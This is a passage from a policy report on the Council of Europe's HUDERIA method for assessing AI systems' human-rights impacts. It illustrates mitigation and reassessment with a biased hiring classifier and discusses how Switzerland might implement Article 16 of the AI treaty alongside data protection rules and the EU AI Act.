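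| Restore | Return people to their earlier position or an equivalent one | Recruiters reconsider wrongly rejected applicants for current vacancies. |
| Compensate | Make up for a loss when other measures are neither possible nor effective | The agency pays applicants who lost a contract that has since ended. |

Before a system is in use, avoiding and mitigating harm matter most. Once it has harmed people, the team may need to act at several levels at once. Correcting the form, for example, would help next year's applicants but not those the agency has already rejected.

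The Council of Europe's announcement of the Methodology, *HUDERIA* (2024), uses a biased hiring tool as an example and suggests adjusting the algorithm or adding human oversight. Adding oversight would achieve little on its own at the agency, where recruiters already make the final decision. It would help only if they regularly read a sample from the bottom of the list and had the time and authority to overrule the ranking.

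### After the design change

Suppose the agency corrects the form, retrains the classifier and tests it on the same applications. The error rate for foreign-diploma holders falls from 15% to 6%, or from 180 people to 72. The rate for everyone else stays at 5%, so the classifier would still wrongly exclude 512 people a year, 440 of them from outside the group the agency set out to help.

The agency now has good reason to return to the zero questions, about whether to use the system at all. At triage, it could compare the classifier with a simple list of required qualifications only in general terms, but it can now test both on the same applications. If the list wrongly excluded 4% of each group, it would harm 400 people, 112 fewer than the improved classifier, with no gap between the groups. The agency would then struggle to justify the classifier. If the list wrongly excluded 9% of each group,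 the classifier would be better for both groups.

HUDERIA does not set a level of remaining harm at which an organisation must stop. Data & Society and ECNL proposed a firmer rule, under which an organisation should not use an algorithm whose impact on marginalised groups it has not mitigated, even if the algorithm serves the state's economic or political interests. This rule would need to define adequate mitigation, since neither the classifier nor the list would eliminate errors.

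### What the finished plan contains

A finished plan sets out the measures for each harm, who is responsible for them and how the organisation will monitor the results. Where appropriate, it also tells affected people what remedies they have. At the agency, the head of recruitment could be responsible for rereading low-ranked applications, the supplier for correcting the classifier and a named manager for suspending it if the problem returns. Each task needs a deadline and a budget.

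The confidential draft also called for a summary of the findings and an assessment of severity completed with input from affected people. The adopted Methodology calls for their input at the planning stage only "if and as appropriate". The Council of Europe lists public communication of findings and plans among its suggested criteria for engagement, but does not require it.

Rights to compensation and other legal remedies come from national and international law, not from HUDERIA. HUDERIA asks teams to consider whether existing complaint procedures work for AI and whether people have enough information to use them. The agency could tell every rejected applicant that software ranked the application, explain the main reasons in plain language and offer a review by someone who cannot see the rank. It should also explain how to complain to a court or equality body, where the law allows such complaints.

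A complaints procedure will not find most of the errors, however. A rejected applicant cannot know that the classifier overlooked a relevant diploma. If one in ten of the 512 wrongly excluded people complained, the agency would hear from about 51, so it has to look for the others itself.

Data & Society and ECNL also wanted people to be able to use the assessment as evidence when seeking a remedy, and to challenge the assessment itself. HUDERIA provides no way to appeal an assessment. A successful challenge could force the agency to correct an error rate or consider a group it had ignored, whereas a review of one application might help one person.

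### When to assess the system again

The Council of Europe expects review to continue until an organisation retires the system. Changes to the data, model, supplier or purpose can make an earlier assessment out of date, as can a security problem or a harmful incident. For example, the agency should do a new assessment if it retrains the classifier or starts using it for permanent jobs.

Changes outside the system matter too. A new law might recognise more foreign diplomas, or a large employer might close, bringing people with different work histories to the agency. Applicants might also start using chatbots to write their CVs, which would make old patterns in the text less informative.

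Retraining the classifier carries a risk because the agency has performance data only on people it hired, most of whom the classifier ranked highly. New training data could therefore appear to confirm the classifier's old mistakes. Regular checks of rejected applications would help reveal the problem.

According to the 2024 announcement, the HUDERIA Methodology "requires regular reassessments", but HUDERIA sets no interval, threshold or event that triggers one. This flexibility suits the range of systems covered, since a model that learns continuously needs more frequent checks than one that seldom changes. But it also allows a team to postpone a review indefinitely. Data & Society and ECNL wanted clearly identified events that would make an assessment compulsory. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) similarly recommends tracking errors and complaints, and updating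 an assessment after a material change in the model, provider or context.

The agency can set its own rules for monitoring and reassessment in the mitigation plan. It might check error rates every three months and reassess the classifier after any retraining, or whenever one group's error rate reaches twice that of other applicants. It should choose these triggers, like the method for rating harms, before it sees the results.

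### Signs of an assessment done only on paper

Data & Society and ECNL warned that organisations could carry out "performative" assessments to legitimise systems they already intended to use. None of the following signs proves bad faith, but each is a reason to look more closely at the step concerned:

- **Stakeholder analysis:** The file names vulnerable groups, but only managers or professionals spoke for them.
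- **Reflection on the team's standpoint:** Team members describe their backgrounds but do not identify a missing viewpoint or invite anyone new.
- **Objectives and method:** Consultation begins after the organisation has made the important decisions, or uses a format that excludes the people most at risk.
- **Implementation:** The organisation records how many people attended, but not what they objected to or how it responded.
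- **Risk and impact assessment:** The ratings are the same as in COBRA, with no explanation of how harms occur and only an average error rate for all applicants.
- **Mitigation plan:** The main measure is "human oversight", with no named person, time or authority to overrule the system.
- **Zero questions:** The team repeats its earlier answers without comparing the improved system with a simpler alternative.
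- **Remedies:** A complaints address exists, but rejected applicants never learn that software ranked them.
- **Iterative review:** The plan promises regular monitoring but gives no date or trigger, and the assessment predates the current version of the system.

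## Trials so far, and what HUDERIA can do for Switzerland

HUDERIA leaves so much to its users that its value depends on how they apply it. The Council of Europe began training officials and trying out the method in 2025. Most of the public information about those trials comes from the records of two committee meetings.

### Training and pilots

The HUDERIA Academy took place in Strasbourg from 16 to 18 June 2025. About 90 people attended, from ministries of justice, ombudsperson institutions, data protection authorities, security services and national parliaments. The event was mainly an introduction, since several delegations were new to the method. According to the Council of Europe, early feedback was positive. The HUDERIA Platform sessions followed on 19 and 20 June. Two trainers, Jordi Ascensi and Murielle Popa-Fabre, told the CAI about their experience of both events, but the CAI's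 minutes do not describe the Platform's exercises or results.

In September 2025 a pilot workshop in Bucharest applied HUDERIA to cybercrime. Participants examined a case study for risk factors in data collection, the model's behaviour and dealings with stakeholders. Morgan Briggs of the Alan Turing Institute told the CAI that this kind of practice helped people become familiar with the method. That is plausible, but the participants had no real system to change.

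The Ukrainian pilot came closer to real use. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation runs a sandbox for AI and blockchain start-ups, a programme in which young companies develop products with advice from public authorities. Experts from the relevant ministries, including health and education, take part directly. Ukraine's delegation said that regulators learn which problems companies run into and can adjust policy in response. Start-ups can also still redesign their products cheaply, so a sandbox is a good place to test whether HUDERIA leads companies to change their designs. But the minutes do not give the number of companies, describe their systems or record any design changes.

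None of the published accounts measures whether HUDERIA changed a system or prevented harm. To find out, an evaluator would need a record of each system before the assessment and a comparison with similar systems that went through another kind of review. If the employment agency's error rates fell after a HUDERIA assessment, the evaluator could credit HUDERIA only by showing that the agency's ordinary testing would have missed the problem.

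There are some signs of interest beyond the workshops. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), on the CDNET's first meeting in April 2026, notes that several organisations applying for observer status called HUDERIA a model they "use, implement, or draw inspiration from". That phrase could mean anything from running full assessments to borrowing ideas, and the applicants had a reason to mention the committee's own method. South Korea and Egypt also stressed the importance of aligning national approaches with international models such as HUDERIA.

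The Council of Europe is considering an online tool to make the questions interactive and easier to combine with other methods. In November 2025 its Secretariat proposed a feasibility study, and in April 2026 the CDNET welcomed the idea. The Secretariat is also preparing a HUDERIA Health Academy with the OECD and the Council of Europe's biomedicine committee. Better evidence may come from the organisation's internal oversight office, although the evaluation it began in 2025 covers the relevance and effectiveness of all the Council of Europe's work on AI, of which HUDERIA is only a small part.

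### What the treaty requires

The Framework Convention sets its baseline for risk management in Article 16, the only article in Chapter V. Switzerland's Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) explains most of this article in its factsheets for a working day with outside organisations, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025). The table lists each duty, the help HUDERIA offers with it, and the decisions HUDERIA leaves to the state.

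| Article 16 | Duty | Help from HUDERIA | Left to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | Adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | All four elements | Making organisations carry out the work |
| 2(a) | Take account of a system's context and intended use | COBRA's lists of risk factors | Deciding which systems need an assessment |
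| 2(b) | Take account of the severity and probability of impacts | The rating of harms | Setting a common threshold |
| 2(c) | Consider, where appropriate, the views of stakeholders, especially people whose rights are at stake | The stakeholder engagement process | Deciding when consultation is compulsory |
| 2(d) | Apply the measures repeatedly throughout the system's life cycle | Iterative review | Setting dates or events that trigger a review |
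| 2(e) | Monitor risks and adverse impacts | Monitoring under the mitigation plan | Giving someone the power to check |
| 2(f) | Document risks, impacts and the approach to managing them | The assessment file | Requiring organisations to keep and produce records |
| 2(g) | Require testing, where appropriate, before first use and after significant changes | Questions about data and performance | Imposing the requirement and choosing standards |
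| Paragraph 3 | Seek to ensure that adverse impacts are adequately addressed, and document them | The mitigation plan | Enforcement |
| Paragraph 4 | Assess the need for a moratorium, ban or other measure for uses the state considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Evidence from triage and the zero questions | The decision itself |

HUDERIA is most useful for paragraph 2, where a state needs a workable way to examine individual systems. It is least useful for paragraph 4, because a project team can abandon its own classifier, but only a public authority can decide whether anyone in the country may use such a system.

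The items in the last column do not always require a new statute, because the treaty allows "legislative, administrative or other measures". For example, a government can instruct its own offices to carry out assessments, but it will usually need legislation to impose the same duty on companies.

Two duties outside Chapter V also need institutions. Article 14 requires effective remedies for violations of human rights, and Article 26 requires one or more independent oversight bodies with enough powers, expertise and money. HUDERIA cannot create such a body, but a completed HUDERIA file could give it useful evidence.

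The treaty's obligations apply directly to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each state declares whether it will apply the treaty's main obligations or address the risks by other appropriate means. Switzerland could therefore comply without giving companies the same assessment duty as federal offices.

### When the treaty takes effect

The treaty needs five signatories to agree to be bound, including at least three Council of Europe member states. Three months must then pass, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the last necessary ratification came on 10 January, for instance, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

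The European Union ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026. This counts towards the five ratifications required, but not towards the three that must come from member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The CDNET's draft report of 8 June mentions no other ratification. If no other signatory had ratified by then, the treaty still needed four more, at least three of them from member states. Moldova, Canada and Israel had told the committee in April that they were working to speed up ratification.

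### The Swiss plan and its delay

In November 2023 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, commissioned an overview of possible approaches to AI regulation. The Bundesamt für Justiz laid the legal groundwork in its *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) then reported to the government in its *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (12 February 2025).

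The Federal Council decided the same day to ratify the treaty and bring it into Swiss law. It chose to amend laws sector by sector where possible and to limit general rules to areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for OFCOM, signed the treaty on 27 March 2025, according to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, an article from the Bern University of Applied Sciences. Signing the treaty did not bind Switzerland to it. Parliament must still approve ratification, and voters may be able to force a referendum.

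The justice department had until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft law for public consultation, with help from Rösti's department and the foreign ministry. Rösti's department also had to draw up a plan of non-binding measures. The consultation has not opened, and Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* reported on 28 October 2026 that the government now plans it for spring 2027.

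OFCOM published two documents that day, a survey of current and planned AI measures across federal bodies and a toolkit for associations and companies that want to write voluntary AI codes. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) describes the same division between binding measures and voluntary commitments. Voluntary codes could encourage companies to try HUDERIA, but the content of the draft law matters more for Article 16.

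Switzerland has had unusual influence over HUDERIA through OFCOM's Thomas Schneider, who chaired the CAI when it separated HUDERIA from the treaty. In April 2026 the CDNET elected him vice-chair. Switzerland can therefore help shape the unfinished parts of the Model while drafting its own law, although neither role commits the Federal Council to using HUDERIA in Switzerland.

### What Swiss officials have written about assessments

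In its factsheets, the Bundesamt für Justiz calls HUDERIA a non-binding but relatively detailed practical guide to implementing Article 16, which states can adapt freely. Three weeks later the CAI adopted the Model, in which it states that HUDERIA is not a means of implementing the treaty. The two positions are compatible in practice, since a state can use the method without treating that as proof of compliance. But the Swiss wording suggests a closer link than the Council of Europe intended.

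The justice office is firmer about the need for an assessment. It treats a dedicated impact assessment before a system is used, and possibly after major changes, as the core of Article 16. The article uses the broader term "measures", so the office favours a recognisable procedure over a set of general policies. It does not say the procedure must be HUDERIA.

Article 22 of the Swiss Federal Act on Data Protection already requires private organisations and federal bodies to carry out a data protection impact assessment when they plan to process personal data in a way that poses a high risk to people's personality or fundamental rights. They describe the processing, assess the risks and plan safeguards. They judge the level of risk themselves, as under HUDERIA, and the law prescribes no single method.

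The justice office concludes that this assessment alone would not satisfy the treaty. It does not cover systems that use no personal data, and it mainly protects rights closely connected with such data. It does not directly include protection from discrimination, particularly in the private sector. A private recruitment firm using the agency's classifier could therefore secure its applicants' files and explain why it needs them without comparing the classifier's error rates for people with Swiss and foreign diplomas.

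Enforcement is also uneven. If a high risk remains despite safeguards, the organisation normally consults the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner, but a private organisation can consult its own data protection adviser instead, so companies very rarely go to the Commissioner. There is no immediate penalty for failing to carry out a required assessment, but the Commissioner can order the assessment under threat of a fine of up to 250,000 francs, and can suspend or stop the processing.

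Oversight of the whole treaty would require legislation. The Commissioner, the financial regulator FINMA, OFCOM and cantonal authorities each supervise only part of the field, and some lack the independence that Article 26 requires. Parliament could create a new AI authority or extend an existing mandate, but the justice office warns that extending a mandate could split responsibility between several bodies.

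The office considers statutory bans on particular state uses of AI largely symbolic, because the constitution already forbids public authorities to restrict fundamental rights without a legal basis or to violate their core. Companies are not subject to that constitutional test, so Parliament would have to pass a law to ban a private use. The office gives emotion recognition and social scoring as examples of practices a ban might cover.

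### Business, civil society and politicians

The business federation economiesuisse supports the Federal Council's decision not to copy the EU AI Act. It wants rules that suit Switzerland but remain compatible with those of its main trading partners, especially the EU. This position is not evidence that economiesuisse supports HUDERIA. An adaptable method like HUDERIA would fit it, but so would a voluntary code with no human rights assessment.

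*Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025) lists the participants and discussion topics for the justice office's working day on 27 October 2025, but not the participants' positions. The list includes representatives of economiesuisse, the telecoms company Swisscom, a consumer federation, the Federal Commission for Women's Issues and AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that examines automated decisions. AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch, AlgorithmWatch CH, is also an observer at the CDNET, where it can comment on HUDERIA, but neither form of participation shows what AlgorithmWatch thinks of the method.

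The political climate favours light rules. In July 2026 Rösti called international AI governance positive if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Nearly 30 of the 246 members of parliament have since formed a group on AI, with support from the software company Salesforce and the user association SwissAI. The group's president, Dominik Blunschy, wants good conditions for innovation and clear guardrails where necessary, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026). An assessment duty is therefore still possible, but it would probably have to be narrow.

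### The EU's own assessment

Some Swiss organisations will also have to consider the EU AI Act, which can apply to those outside the EU when they use a system's output in the EU. Article 27 requires certain deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. This requirement mainly covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk systems, along with some uses in credit and insurance. A Swiss manufacturer that uses AI to screen applicants for its German factory may therefore fall under the Act without having to carry out this assessment.

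The duty applies from 2 December 2027. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on a standard questionnaire, announced in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the Commission also invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and notify a market surveillance authority of the results.

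| | HUDERIA | Swiss data protection assessment | EU Article 27 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal duty** | None | Yes, for high-risk data processing | Yes, for certain deployers from 2 December 2027 |
| **Subject** | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Personality and fundamental rights linked to personal data | Fundamental rights |
| **Timing** | Whole life cycle, including design | Before the processing starts | Before first use, with updates |
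| **Method** | Adaptable questions and steps | No single method | Standard template, still in draft |
| **Outside check** | None required | Commissioner, in some cases | Results go to an authority |

The EU assessment is narrower than HUDERIA, but Article 27 makes it mandatory for the organisations it covers. Such an organisation could reuse much of its HUDERIA work, including its lists of affected groups, possible harms and complaint procedures. It would still have to enter the results in the EU template, and it would have to do the EU assessment even if it had stopped at HUDERIA's triage stage.

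### Choosing a Swiss approach

The Federal Council could recommend HUDERIA as guidance, which would be quick and would suit its preference for voluntary measures. It could also instruct federal offices to use the method, which would be a real step towards meeting Article 16. But companies could ignore the recommendation, and the instruction would not bind the cantons. This is a serious gap, because the treaty would bind Switzerland as a whole and the cantons run services such as policing, schools and regional employment centres.

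Adapting parts of HUDERIA would take more work but produce a more usable tool. Swiss officials could shorten the COBRA questions, add them to existing data protection forms and set a threshold that project teams cannot change. They would have to write some of the remaining material themselves or wait for the Council of Europe to produce it. In April 2026 the CDNET sent its draft on stakeholder engagement back for revision, with calls for more attention to people a system affects indirectly, and postponed work on templates.

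Relying on data protection assessments would burden organisations least, because they already know the procedure, which the Commissioner can enforce. Parliament could extend it to cover discrimination and systems that do not use personal data. Without such changes, this option is inadequate according to the justice office's own analysis.

A statutory duty to assess certain AI systems would fill most of the gaps, and it is the only one of these options that could reliably cover private companies on matters beyond data protection. The Bundesamt für Justiz wants a method that is precise enough to prevent harm, is not so burdensome that organisations avoid it, and does not duplicate data protection assessments. Parliament could meet those aims by limiting the duty to systems that strongly influence decisions about people's rights and by accepting a single assessment for both this duty and data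 protection.

The law could also refer to an outside standard for the method. The justice office is considering this for technical standards and names impact assessments as a possible use. HUDERIA would be awkward to adopt this way, because a team whose only duty was to "apply HUDERIA" could skip consultation and still claim to have complied. If the reference automatically included later editions, an international committee could change Swiss organisations' duties by issuing a new one.

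The best choice is therefore a short legal provision that requires assessments, supported by an adapted version of HUDERIA. The law should settle who must assess a system, what level of risk triggers a full assessment, when affected people must have a say and which authority can demand the results, while HUDERIA can supply the questions for the assessment. A private recruitment firm could then keep a single file covering its use of applicants' data and its classifier's error rates for each group, and an authority could order it to fix the classifier if one group fared much worse. Cantons would need matching rules for their own employment centres.
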